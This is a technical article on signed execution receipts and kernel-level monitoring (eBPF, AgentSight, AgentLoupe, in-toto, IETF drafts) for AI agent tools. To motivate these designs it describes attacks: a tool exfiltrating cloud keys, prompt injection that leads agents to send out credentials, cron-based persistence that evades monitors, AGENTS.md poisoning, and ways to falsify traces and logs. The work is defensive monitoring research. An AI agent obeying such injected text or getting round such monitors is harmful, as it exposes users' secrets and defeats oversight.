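# Signed execution receipts for AI agent tools: checking what a tool did against what it declared

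## What an execution receipt records and what it is checked against

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools for tasks such as reading files, searching the web, editing code and sending email. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks the next action. Third parties write many of these tools, and a tool that runs on the user's computer can usually do anything there that the user can.

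A signed execution receipt lists the files a tool opened during one run, the network addresses it connected to and the programs it started. A digital signature on the receipt exposes any later change. The receipt becomes useful once someone compares it with the tool author's statement of what the tool needs. A tool that opens files or contacts machines not listed in that statement is either badly documented or doing something its users never agreed to.

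### How an agent calls a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools over MCP is called an MCP server, even if it runs on a laptop, and the part of the agent that talks to it is called the client. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specifies how they communicate. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions, which the client passes to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, such as `get_weather` and "New York", and the server returns a result. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer example, in which a user wants documentation for some source code. The model requests files from one server and web pages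 from another, each result is added to the text the model works from, and a final call writes a README file.

Strictly, a "tool" in MCP is one function, and a server may offer several. But the operating system grants permissions to the server program as a whole rather than to each tool.

In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches a local server as a subprocess, a program started by another program. The two exchange messages, one per line, over the subprocess's standard input and output. Between reading a request and writing its answer, the server may open a file, connect to a network address or start another program. It does this through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. These calls do not pass through the message channel, so they are not visible to the client.

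The kernel does check them, but against the rights of a user account, and a subprocess normally runs under the account of whoever started it. A weather tool can therefore read the user's SSH keys if the user can. Bühler and colleagues report that many MCP servers run this way, with the agent's privileges and no isolation. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists users' lack of insight into the commands being run among the risks of local servers. It requires a client with one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval, but the command line doesn't show what the program will open. It only recommends putting the server in a sandbox, which limits the files and network it can reach.

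### What a description and a signature leave out

An MCP tool definition consists of a name, a description, schemas for the input and output, and some optional extras. It has no field for files, hosts or programs. The closest it comes is four yes-or-no annotations, which a server can use to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with the outside world. These annotations are only hints. Model Context Protocol (2026), published in March, says that a server can claim to be read-only and delete the user's files anyway, and it refers anyone who needs a guarantee to sandboxing and network controls. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), already classed tools as "arbitrary code execution". Even an accurate hint is coarse, since "in contact with the outside world" applies both to a tool that queries a map service and to one that uploads the user's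 keys.

Bühler and colleagues reproduce a case from GitHub, a "Google Maps MCP Server" with an innocuous description. Its code first sets the host to `maps.googleapis.com`. A few lines later, it builds a second address from two lists of character codes, the first of which is 51, 53, 46, 51, 52. Decoded and joined, the lists give 35.34.36.78, which replaces Google's address. The model receives only the description, which contains no reason to avoid the tool.

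Agent skills have the same gap. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and often some scripts, which an agent loads when a task seems to need it. The format has an experimental `allowed-tools` field, but an entry such as `Read` doesn't specify a path. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* makes this point and adds that a developer may inspect a skill days before the agent first runs its scripts, in the middle of another task. grith sells software that enforces limits on agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check the point about `allowed-tools` against the format.

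Signing the tool does not help with this, because a signature establishes only who released the tool and that the bytes are the ones they released. As grith notes, a compromised publisher can sign malicious instructions. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from data. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this key produced the signature and that the data is unchanged. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if even one byte of the data changes.

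A manifest is the tool author's machine-readable request for the files, hosts, programs and secrets the tool needs. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, sets a policy stating what the tool may actually have, which may be less than the author requested. If the author requests a network connection and the operator doesn't want to allow one, the policy leaves it out. An observed action is a violation if either the manifest or the policy has no entry that covers it.

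### A release-notes tool and its six events

A hypothetical tool called release-notes drafts a summary of the changes in a new version of some software. Its manifest allows it to read the repository (the folder that holds the project's code and history), write the file `notes.md`, start the program `git`, and connect to `api.example.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. In one run, it does all four and two other things that the manifest does not mention.

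| Event | What the tool did | Kind of action | Manifest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files in the repository | File read | Read the repository |
| 2 | Started `git` | Subprocess | Start `git` |
| 3 | Read `~/.aws/credentials` | File read | None |
| 4 | Connected to `api.example.com:443` | Network connection | Connect to `api.example.com:443` |
| 5 | Connected to `203.0.113.7:443` | Network connection | None |
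| 6 | Wrote `notes.md` | File write | Write `notes.md` |

The file in event 3 holds the keys that Amazon's command-line software uses to access a cloud account. The user still gets good release notes, so they have no reason to look further.

A real list would be longer, because an actual run would also load system libraries, look up host names and open temporary files, and somebody would have to decide which of those to count. Events 3 and 5 together suggest that the tool sent the keys to a stranger, but they don't prove it, because they record only that the tool read a file and made a connection, not what it sent.

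### Behaviour receipts and call receipts

Developers use "receipt" for two different records. A behaviour receipt lists the files, network connections and subprocesses observed in a run, which here means all six rows. A call receipt records that an agent called a tool, along with the inputs, outputs or decision. For the same run, a call receipt might record that a particular agent called release-notes at 14:02 with two version numbers as arguments, and that the call succeeded. This receipt would be accurate and its signature would verify, but it would not include events 3 and 5.

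The difference comes from where the recording happens. Software that makes call receipts typically sits in the client or between client and server, where it can read the messages between them. The server reads the credentials file through the kernel, so that software doesn't see the read. The Model Context Protocol advises clients to log tool usage for audit, but such a log would miss the read too.

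Most of the receipts developers published in 2026 appear to be call receipts. For example, a receipt from Prismer-AI's *signet* holds the tool's name, the parameters and their hash, the target server, the signer's public key, a timestamp, a random value and the signature. The project's description opens with the question of whether the user can prove "exactly what it did", but it guarantees only that the agent's key "signed intent to call tool Y" at a given time. Prismer-AI says this does not prove the server executed the action, and offers a second signature, from the server, to cover that. The second signature could settle whether a call took place if both parties are honest, but it settles very little when the tool itself is under suspicion, because the tool holds the second key.

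Other designs vary in how much of the call they keep. The product in Glama's *agent receipts* signs hashes of the input and output, so the data stays on the user's machine. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body, keeps the tool name, the decision, a tier and a time, and deliberately omits the contents of the request. In Vouched's *A tamper-evident audit trail for every MCP tool call*, the server's side signs each response. Vouched criticizes ordinary logs because the code that handled a call also wrote the log entry. That criticism is fair, but it also applies in part to a signature made on the server's side.

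*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes another such format and names seven parallel drafts. Its definition of an action includes writing a file. However, a receipt records only an action that the agent attempted and the deployment selected for recording, so a file that a tool opens without the agent requesting it need not appear.

The two kinds are easy to confuse. *Static technical, static governance, dynamic attestation*, by razukc, sorts MCP security tools by the question each is used to answer, and assigns "what did this server actually do" to signed receipts, one per tool call. A recorder that reads only the messages can show only what the agent asked for and what the server replied. That record is useful when, for instance, a customer disputes an order that an agent placed, but such a recorder would not have caught the release-notes tool. *Clawed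 and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaks a credentials file and deletes a project's history while the logs show only "seemingly legitimate tool invocations".

### Who could falsify a receipt

Bühler and colleagues assume one adversary, whoever controls a malicious MCP server. That scope is reasonable for a system that blocks actions as they happen. Receipts are used later as evidence, so their designers also have to consider the people who keep them. Four parties could be dishonest or compromised, and each controls a different part of the receipt.

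The tool's author writes the manifest, so an author who wants the cloud keys can request read access to the whole home directory. Event 3 then counts as declared behaviour, and the comparison finds no mismatch even though the receipt is accurate. The author should not be able to change the list of events, so the observer (the component that records behaviour) must be separate from the tool, which could otherwise omit any event from its own record.

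The publisher of a later update may be the original author with new intentions, someone who bought the project, or someone who stole the author's password. Bühler and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until users trust it and then turns malicious through an update. Whoever publishes the update can falsify the tool's identity by releasing different code under the same name. A receipt that records only the name "release-notes" could refer to last month's harmless code or to today's. A hash of the exact code that ran removes the ambiguity, and a hash of the manifest does the same when an update quietly widens the tool's permissions.

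The agent can also be misled by text it reads. In the scenario from Chen and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues on GitHub, and one of them contains hidden instructions to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents away. The agent complies, using the developer's own access. An agent misled this way controls which tool is called, with what arguments, and for what stated reason. If it also signs the receipt, its signature is genuine, but the stated reason for the call is false. The recorded events remain trustworthy only while the agent cannot reach the observer or the signing key, which is hard to ensure on an ordinary laptop. Prismer-AI, for example, keeps keys in the user's home directory with file permissions that block other accounts. An agent with a shell runs under the user's own account, so the remaining barrier is the key's encryption, which is on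 by default.

The operator who keeps the log has the most power, especially if the operator also holds the signing key. Sahu acknowledges that whoever holds the key can produce a well-formed log of events that never happened, or edit the history and sign it again. Actions that nobody recorded leave no trace. Someone can also remove the most recent entries from a log, and the shorter log will still verify. The timestamps are only readings from the signer's own clock. An operator facing a lawsuit over leaked keys could drop the release-notes run from the log. Detecting this requires a witness, a party outside the operator's control that stores the log's length and latest hash.

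### From a record to a response

Using receipts takes five steps, each of which depends on the one before. First, an observer outside the tool records what the tool does. A signer then signs the record so that later changes can be detected. Next, someone checks the log for missing records, because the operator could have removed a receipt that showed a problem. The fourth step is to compare the events with the manifest and the policy, which makes events 3 and 5 of the release-notes run stand out. The last step is to respond by stopping a run, warning people before they install the tool, or publishing an advisory, which is a public notice that names the affected versions, the evidence and the remedy. No deployed system is known to carry out all five steps, but working systems exist for each one.

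## AgentSight and AgentLoupe: observing a tool's behaviour from the operating system kernel

A malicious tool could leave events out of its own log, and even a harmless tool's log has gaps. Anand (2026), in the talk *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, points out that such a log holds only what the programmer thought to record and misses the work of subprocesses, and that a crafted input can make the program skip the line that writes the entry. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test bench for MCP servers, records protocol messages instead of relying on the agent's account, because agents can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools they called.

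Since a tool's system calls all reach the kernel, an observer there can record them without the tool's cooperation.

### Recording an event with eBPF

eBPF is a Linux feature that lets a privileged user load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first checks that a program will finish and will access only permitted memory. The user then attaches it to a hook, a point in the code, and the program runs whenever execution reaches that point. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, describe the main kinds. Tracepoints are hooks that the kernel's developers provide, for instance where a system call begins and ends. A kprobe attaches to almost any kernel function, and a uprobe attaches to a function in an ordinary program or library.

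Hooks on three system calls would cover most of the release-notes run. `execve` starts a program, so a hook there records the launch of `git`. `openat` opens a file, and its arguments include the path of the credentials file. `connect` supplies the address 203.0.113.7 and port 443. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) monitors machine-learning models this way. Its eBPF program ignores any process that is not on a watch list. It copies the raw IP address and port of each connection, and it saves a file's path when the process opens the file, because later reads identify the file only by a number.

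The manifest allows `api.example.com`, but the `connect` record contains only an IP address. To match them, the observer also has to record how the tool looked up the name. Otherwise, the permitted connection will look like a violation.

A hook at the start of a system call shows only that the tool tried something, and the kernel may still refuse. Houssel and colleagues found that adding a second hook at the end to record the outcome roughly doubles the work per event. They also describe how a tool can falsify the record. When a call starts, an argument such as a file name is often still in the tool's own memory, so the tool can change it after the observer reads it but before the kernel does. Of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, 282 take at least one such argument. Hooks in the Linux Security Modules framework, which the kernel uses for access checks, are more resistant because the kernel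 has copied the argument by the time they run. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both hook system calls, so this weakness probably applies to them.

Recorders can also lose events under load. Houssel and colleagues stress-tested five open-source recorders. The four that build a graph of events lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads, while the one that only streams raw events lost none. A receipt from a lossy recorder could omit the credentials file without any indication. Coverage also depends on which kernel interfaces the observer watches.

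Observing from the kernel makes the observer harder to tamper with. By default, only a privileged user can load eBPF programs, so a tool or a misled agent running under an ordinary account can't simply remove one. An agent with administrator rights can, and so can the operator, who already has those rights.

### How AgentSight joins model traffic to kernel events

A kernel record doesn't show why a program ran. If `bash` writes to a source file, the agent may be doing the refactoring the user asked for, or planting a backdoor because of something it read on a web page. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore records the agent's conversation with its model as well as its system activity, and joins the two.

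The conversation travels over the network encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. AgentSight places uprobes on `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the library functions through which a program sends and receives encrypted data, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. This requires no change to the agent. According to AgentSight's documentation, the default hook doesn't find the TLS library in Claude Code, Node.js and Gemini CLI because they carry it inside their own executables. AgentSight's `record` command solves this by locating the executable itself. eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, released after the paper, also lists Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw among the agents it can observe.

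A second eBPF program records program starts, file opens and connections. It also builds a process tree so that it can discard events from any process that does not descend from the agent. It filters inside the kernel, which keeps the volume of events manageable.

AgentSight then uses three signals to link a model's reply to the events that followed. It checks that the process descends from the agent, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and searches the reply for file names, web addresses or commands that reappear as arguments of system calls. A second language model then reads the joined trace and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

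Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases:

- **A planted attack.** An agent had to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent obeyed them and sent `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, to a collection server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and traced the whole path from the web page to the upload. The second model judged it an attack with high confidence.
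- **A stuck agent.** A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. The second model identified the repeated tool error as the cause.
- **Six cooperating agents.** In a trace of 3,153 merged events, AgentSight found agents waiting for each other because they were competing for locked files.

These are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues report no rate of false alarms or missed attacks. The planted attack also suited the method because the agent's own processes carried out the theft during the session.

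The AgentSight paper measures overhead by timing Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. The slowdown was 3.4% for understanding a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, averaging 2.9%. The individual figures are rough because there were only three runs and the model's response time varies, but the overhead seems small.

### Which tool call caused this event?

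AgentSight links an event to a model's reply, but a receipt for one tool call must link the event to that specific call. The kernel doesn't provide this link. Anand explains that kernel events carry process numbers while MCP requests carry request numbers, and one server process may handle many requests at once.

This matters less if release-notes runs as a separate local server, because an observer can identify the tool from its process and that process's descendants. Reading the credentials file is then a violation whichever call led to it. Identifying the tool is harder with agent skills, because the agent may run a skill's scripts through the same shell that it uses for everything else. Anyone who wants to know whether a user's request or a poisoned web page triggered the theft still needs to find the particular call.

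Anand proposes that the server write its process number and the current request number into a table shared with the kernel. Every subprocess then inherits the request number. This seems to work if the server is honest and handles one request at a time. A table with one entry per process can't separate two requests that the same process handles at once. A malicious server could also enter the wrong number, so the check would again rely on the tool's own report.

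Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that matching by timestamp is unsafe when several agents or tools work at once, and that attributing an action to the wrong one can be worse than admitting that the source is unknown. Their system looks for a process that fits the command declared in a tool call, by default within three seconds. It links the two only if exactly one observed process fits, and marks the link as inferred rather than causal. The system could still link a call to the wrong process in one of their tests, where they removed the true process from the record and left one similar process in place.

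ExecWeave's portable recorder often has such gaps. It runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, and takes periodic snapshots instead of hooking the kernel. When Wong and Chen tested it on processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, snapshots every 20 milliseconds caught 18 of 30, and snapshots every 500 milliseconds caught none. The recorder also made their three Linux test workloads take 62% to 409% longer.

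Process ancestry fails when an agent's work continues after the agent exits. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using cron, the Linux service that runs programs at set times. A compromised agent writes a script, adds an hourly cron entry for it, then exits. An hour later, cron starts a shell, which runs the script and connects to the attacker's machine. Cron isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards these events. Even without the filter, the events occur an hour later, far outside a half-second window.

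Widening the time window wouldn't help much. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found 24 pairs in which one session reused files from another. A ten-minute window recovered only 6 of those pairs, and the median gap before reuse was 8.8 days. A window of several days would match almost everything on the machine. However, these data concern hand-offs between sessions rather than attacks.

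### How AgentLoupe follows a cause through files

AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented at a workshop in autumn 2026, attaches a label to whatever the agent touches. Like AgentSight, it reads the agent's traffic at the TLS library. An eBPF program recognises a new prompt by keywords near the start of the message and assigns it a number, for example 7. In the cron attack, the label would then travel as follows:

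1. The thread that sent the prompt carries label 7, and any process it starts inherits the label.
2. When one of these processes writes the script and the cron entry, AgentLoupe stores label 7 against each file's inode, the kernel's internal record of that file.
3. An hour later, cron opens the entry and takes on label 7. The shell that runs the script gets it too.
4. The shell connects to the attacker's machine, and AgentLoupe stores label 7 with the socket, the kernel's record of that connection.

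An auditor can then collect every event labelled 7 and arrive back at the original prompt, with no guess based on time.

If every process that opens a labelled file takes on its label, the label may soon spread to much of the machine. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each independent prompt a new number and recording a link to the earlier one. It also stops old labels from replacing newer ones and blocks labels from other sessions, but still logs the blocked transfers.

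Bao and colleagues tested two attacks. In the cron attack, AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and traced the delayed connection back to the prompt behind the script. In the second attack, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran a harmless test command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the label on the file. A language model that reviewed the traces rated both attacks at threat level 5, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

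Both results come from planted attacks. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, and they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

They did compare running times, using Claude Code with five runs per task. The table shows the slowdown relative to a run with no observer, next to the figures from the original AgentSight paper. The tasks are similar, but the machines and model versions differ.

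| Task | AgentSight, 2025 paper | AgentSight, 2026 comparison | AgentLoupe, labels not spreading | AgentLoupe, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The full version's overhead averages 6.7%, consistent with the claimed average of under 8%. Most of the overhead comes from spreading the labels, especially during compilation, which makes many system calls. The negative value is presumably noise, since observing the work shouldn't speed it up.

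*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for labels. Its simpler design marks a process or file only as connected to the agent, without recording which prompt was responsible. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Two versions of the system reconstructed this chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines, with average slowdowns of 0.2 to 3.5%.

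Agent-Warden's file marks disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel clears the file's record from memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel data structures, so a restart would probably erase them too. The median gap between sessions in the data from Khan and K S is 8.8 days, so a laptop could often restart between sessions. Agent-Warden can also link too much, because it connects a parent process to a finished child even if the parent never used the child's output.

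A more basic limit for receipts is that AgentLoupe's labels identify a prompt rather than a tool call, so if one prompt leads to three calls, all three share a label. Neither test involves an MCP server. A local server may already be running when the user types a prompt, and it receives requests over its standard input. The rules Bao and colleagues describe cover process creation, files and sockets, so it isn't clear that the new label would reach such a server.

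### Hashing a file that the tool can still change

A file path alone doesn't identify what a tool read, because the file's contents can change. An observer can add a hash of the file, but that hash depends on when the observer computes it.

`ptrace`, the Linux mechanism behind many debuggers, lets one program control another. The kernel stops the traced process at a system call, and the tracer can examine the arguments and hash the file before letting the process continue. An eBPF tracing program can't wait for the file to be hashed. It records the event and the kernel continues, then an ordinary program reads the record and hashes the file a moment later.

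If a tool runs `helper.sh` and immediately overwrites it with a harmless version, the eBPF observer may hash the harmless version. The receipt's signature would still verify, even though the hash is wrong.

The same caveat appears in the *runtime trace* specification from in-toto, an open-source project that defines formats for signed statements about how people build software. According to the specification, observers that can't pause the process "cannot make as strong guarantees" about the hashes of the files it used. Even pausing doesn't fully protect against this, because it stops only the traced process, and another process could change the file during the pause.

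Pausing adds a lot of overhead, because every traced call requires switches between the tool, the kernel and the tracer. According to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), eBPF can reduce this overhead considerably by doing the work inside the kernel. Houssel and colleagues rate `ptrace` the least efficient of the five approaches they compare. They also note that a process can have only one tracer at a time, so a malicious process can become the tracer first and keep the observer out.

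An operator can avoid the problem for the tool's own code by hashing the files before launch and making them read-only. For files that the tool opens during the run, the receipt should state whether the observer paused the process, so that readers know how much to trust the hashes.

### What a local observer can't record

Some MCP servers run on other people's computers. If release-notes were one of them, the user's machine would record a connection to the server and little else. The file reads and the connection to 203.0.113.7 would happen on the provider's system, where only the provider, or someone it gave access to, could observe them. Wong and Chen describe the same limit for remote MCP servers and hosted models.

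If a local tool uses a TLS library, hooks on that library can recover the text that `connect` leaves out, but the observer then collects prompts, replies and possibly passwords. AgentSight's documentation warns users to treat its logs as sensitive. This risk applies to agent logs generally. Khan and K S found strings resembling credentials in 1,326 raw log records from 16 of their 45 sessions.

The text also doesn't show whether the user wanted the tool to send it. An upload of source code may be a backup or a theft, and the bytes can be identical in both cases.

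## The in-toto runtime trace and the IETF receipt drafts: what gets signed

AgentSight and AgentLoupe each write a log in their own format, and anyone who controls the log can edit it. Turning such a log into a receipt requires choosing the fields, writing them in a format other software can read, and signing the result. in-toto already has a format for describing what happened during a software build, and its fields are close to those of a behaviour receipt. Four drafts that developers sent to the IETF in 2026 have stricter signing rules, but their receipts record calls rather than the tool's behaviour.

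### The fields of a runtime trace

The *runtime trace*, version 0.1, is one of in-toto's formats for signed statements, which the project calls attestations. Each trace lists the system events that a monitor recorded during one step of the work. The format is mainly meant for describing builds. For example, a trace could show that a build ran with no network access and so downloaded nothing. But the specification covers any operation that a monitor can trace, which would include a tool call.

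In the specification's example from October 2022, Tetragon, an eBPF-based monitor, recorded 27 seconds of a container build. The table shows what each field holds in that example and what it could hold for the release-notes run.

| Field | Container build | Release-notes run |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The container image and its hash | The tool's code and its hash |
| `monitor` | Tetragon 0.8.4 | The observer and its version |
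| `tracePolicy` (inside `monitor`) | Two rules, `connect` and `sys-read-follow-prefix` | Rules for file opens, connections and program starts |
| `monitoredProcess` | The build system and the job's name | The machine and the run |
| `monitorLog`: `process` | Programs that started and exited | The start of `git` |
| `monitorLog`: `network` | Absent | Two connections |
| `monitorLog`: `fileAccess` | Absent | Repository files, `~/.aws/credentials`, `notes.md` |

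The subject of a build trace is usually the build's output. For an agent tool, the tool's own code is a better subject, because anyone investigating a suspicious tool will want every receipt for that exact version. If the subject were `notes.md`, they could find the receipt only by looking up that file.

`fileAccess` is the only one of the three lists in `monitorLog` with a fixed format. Each entry gives a file's path and one or more hashes, and a file can appear several times with different hashes if it changed during the build. The specification defines no field to record whether the process read or wrote the file. The release-notes manifest depends on that distinction because it lets the tool read the repository but write only `notes.md`.

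The format of entries under `process` and `network` depends on the monitor, so a reader has to look up the monitor's type before parsing them. One monitor might record a connection as only an IP address, and another as an address, a port and a process number. Software that compares traces with manifests would need a separate parser for each monitor. in-toto may define a common schema later.

A missing list is also ambiguous. A trace must contain at least one of the three lists, and in-toto's parsing rules treat a missing list as an empty one. The Tetragon example has a `connect` rule but no `network` list, so the build may have made no connections, or whoever assembled the trace may have left them out. `tracePolicy` helps by showing what the monitor was looking for, but it is optional, and a note in the specification leaves open whether it should be. The ambiguity matters a lot for the build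 without network access, because the evidence for that claim is the absence of entries.

### A trace that a later job signs

cicd-sensor's *Attestation predicate* shows how one project adapted the format in 2026. cicd-sensor monitors the automated jobs that build, test and release software, and it can stop a job that breaks a rule. Its record builds on version 0.1 of the runtime trace. It lists each remote IP address once and, in a separate list, each domain name the job looked up. It also gives the rules that the job triggered, with a count for each, and a final result of "passed", "detected" or "terminated".

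For the release-notes run, this record would probably contain two IP addresses and one domain name. A reader couldn't tell whether the second address belonged to that domain, because nothing links addresses to names and one domain often has several addresses. The credentials file would appear only if a rule matched it, and then only as a count, because cicd-sensor leaves out `fileAccess`. The project can't yet record files in enough detail, and according to its documentation, an always-empty list would be misleading. That's a sensible concern, but under in-toto's parsing rules, an omitted list means the same as an empty one.

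cicd-sensor doesn't sign its record. On GitHub, it creates the file after the job's ordinary steps have finished, so a later step in the same job normally can't sign it. A separate job downloads the file and signs it with GitHub's attestation service. This arrangement can keep the permission to sign away from the code under observation, which helps if that code turns out to be malicious. However, the signature covers only the file that the second job received. If someone altered the file before then, the service would sign the altered version.

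### Four drafts that record calls

The drafts differ in who signs. In Sahu's format, the component that enforces the operator's rules signs the receipt. It runs next to the agent but is separate from it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines the Acta receipts and usually places the signer in a proxy between the agent and the MCP server, where it decides whether each call may go ahead. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) also puts the signer at the point where the operator controls the agent, and adds a way to register receipts under SCITT, an IETF architecture for public logs of signed statements.

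xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, has the agent itself sign. The caller, meaning whoever gave the agent the task, can add a second signature to the same record. The agent sends the record to the caller, which should check that it really delegated this task and that the hash of the input matches, then sign with a key that never leaves its own process. A caller that signs whatever it receives adds its name but no evidence. Nor do two signatures amount to two observers if one operator controls both keys.

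| Draft | What a receipt records | What its author says it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sahu | The kind of action, its parameters, whether it succeeded, the time | That the log shows everything the agent did |
| Farley | The tool's name, the decision, the time and optionally a policy digest | That a permitted call actually ran |
| xkumakichi | The agent, the caller, the tool's name, hashes of input and output, success, duration | That the record is true, or that the signers did not collude |
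| Toraman | The action, its risk class, a hash of its parameters, the verdict | That the inputs were true, or that the action had its intended effect |

Farley warns that readers often mistake a decision for an execution. They conclude from an "allow" receipt that the tool ran, or from a missing execution receipt that something blocked it. Evidence of the execution belongs in a second receipt, issued after the call returns. Toraman includes a verdict called `EXECUTED`, but it covers actions the system only attempted as well as those it dispatched. So even an "executed" receipt for release-notes wouldn't show that the tool wrote the notes.

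Some of these formats could carry a list of observed events. Sahu's `params` field accepts any JSON value, and the signature covers it. Farley lets developers define new types of receipt. xkumakichi's format allows extra fields, but the signature doesn't cover them. Toraman requires verifiers to reject a receipt with any unknown field. An operator using either of the last two formats would have to sign the behaviour record separately.

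All four are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and none is an IETF standard. They expire within six months and, under their standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. The heading of Toraman's draft reads "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for it lists no intended status. Some of the formats are in use, though. Sahu reports that commercial macOS software produces the receipts, and Farley lists several implementations, many of them from Farley's employer, ScopeBlind.

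### Writing the same record as the same bytes

A signature covers bytes, and two programs can write one record as different bytes. These lines both describe the address and port from event 5 of the release-notes run:

```json
{"port": 443, "address": "203.0.113.7"}
{"address":"203.0.113.7","port":443}
```

A signature computed over one of them would fail on the other, even though both mean the same thing. Canonical JSON avoids this by allowing only one way to write each record. Under the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, the software sorts the field names, removes the spaces, and writes numbers and text in a fixed form, which gives the second line. The signer signs those bytes, and the verifier rebuilds them from the record it received and checks the signature. Farley, xkumakichi and Toraman all use this scheme. Sahu instead fixes the order of the outer fields and sorts only the names inside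 `params`, to match software already in use.

Implementations have to agree on exactly which bytes to hash. In xkumakichi's example, the hash of the word "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, or with 5aa762ae if the JSON quotation marks are included. Unicode can also encode some accented letters in more than one way, so if a storage system converts one encoding to another, a genuine receipt no longer verifies. Programs also write decimal numbers differently, so Sahu recommends whole numbers or text, and Toraman accepts only whole numbers.

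A verifier that is too lenient is also risky. Sahu points out that if its rules are looser than the signer's, it may accept two different receipts as the same.

Linux allows file names that aren't valid text, and JSON can't represent them directly. An observer therefore needs a fixed rule for encoding file paths in a behaviour receipt, or a tool could choose a name that breaks the receipt.

### Finding the right key and the right policy

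All four drafts support the Ed25519 signature method, which produces 64-byte signatures. The verifier needs to get the signer's public key from a source other than the receipt. Otherwise, someone could delete event 3 from the release-notes receipt, sign the shortened version with a new key pair and put the new public key inside, and the signature would match the enclosed key.

For this reason, Farley forbids verifiers from trusting a key just because it came with the receipt. Farley calls a signature checked that way "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. The rule was added after a public test of an earlier version of the draft exposed the gap. Sahu's receipts contain the public key, but the verifier must compare it with a copy obtained separately, for example from its own configuration.

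A receipt also has to identify the rules that applied. Farley's policy digest does this in two stages. The software first hashes each policy file separately. It then makes a list of the file names and their hashes, sorted by name, adds the name of the program that evaluates the policy, and hashes the canonical form of that list. With `H` for the hash function and `C` for canonical JSON, and leaving out a label for the method itself, the digest of a policy with two files is:

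```
digest = H(C(engine, [name_1, H(file_1)], [name_2, H(file_2)]))
```

Joining the files and hashing the result would be simpler, but the hash would not record where each file ends. Files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same hash as files containing "a" and "bc". Someone could move text from one file to another, possibly changing what the rules mean, without changing the hash.

The operator can publish the policy files so that anyone can recompute the digest. A match shows which policy the receipt refers to but not whether that policy was still in force, which Farley treats as a separate check. Toraman's receipts can also hold a policy hash, but each producer chooses how to compute it, so hashes from different producers can't be meaningfully compared. Farley's method would also suit a tool's code, since most tools consist of several files.

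### Chaining the six events

A hash chain connects each record to the one before it. If `record_i` is the *i*th record and `h_i` its hash, the rule is `h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))`. The first record has no predecessor. For the release-notes run, the chain is:

```
h_1 = H(record_1)         read the repository
h_2 = H(record_2, h_1)    started git
h_3 = H(record_3, h_2)    read ~/.aws/credentials
h_4 = H(record_4, h_3)    connected to api.example.com:443
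h_5 = H(record_5, h_4)    connected to 203.0.113.7:443
h_6 = H(record_6, h_5)    wrote notes.md
```

Each record stores the previous record's hash in a field, so record 4 contains `h_3`. Suppose the observer also signs every record, and someone later changes the path in record 3 from `~/.aws/credentials` to `README.md`. The signature on record 3 no longer matches, and its new hash differs from the `h_3` stored in record 4. Records 5 and 6 still pass, because each is checked only against the record just before it, and records 4 and 5 haven't changed.

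The person editing could repair the link by putting the new hash into record 4, but that would invalidate record 4's signature and break the link from record 5, and so on to the end of the chain.

| What the editor does | Record 3 | Record 4 | Record 5 | Record 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the path only | Signature fails | Link fails | Passes | Passes |
| Also recalculates the later links, without the signing key | Signature fails | Signature fails | Signature fails | Signature fails |
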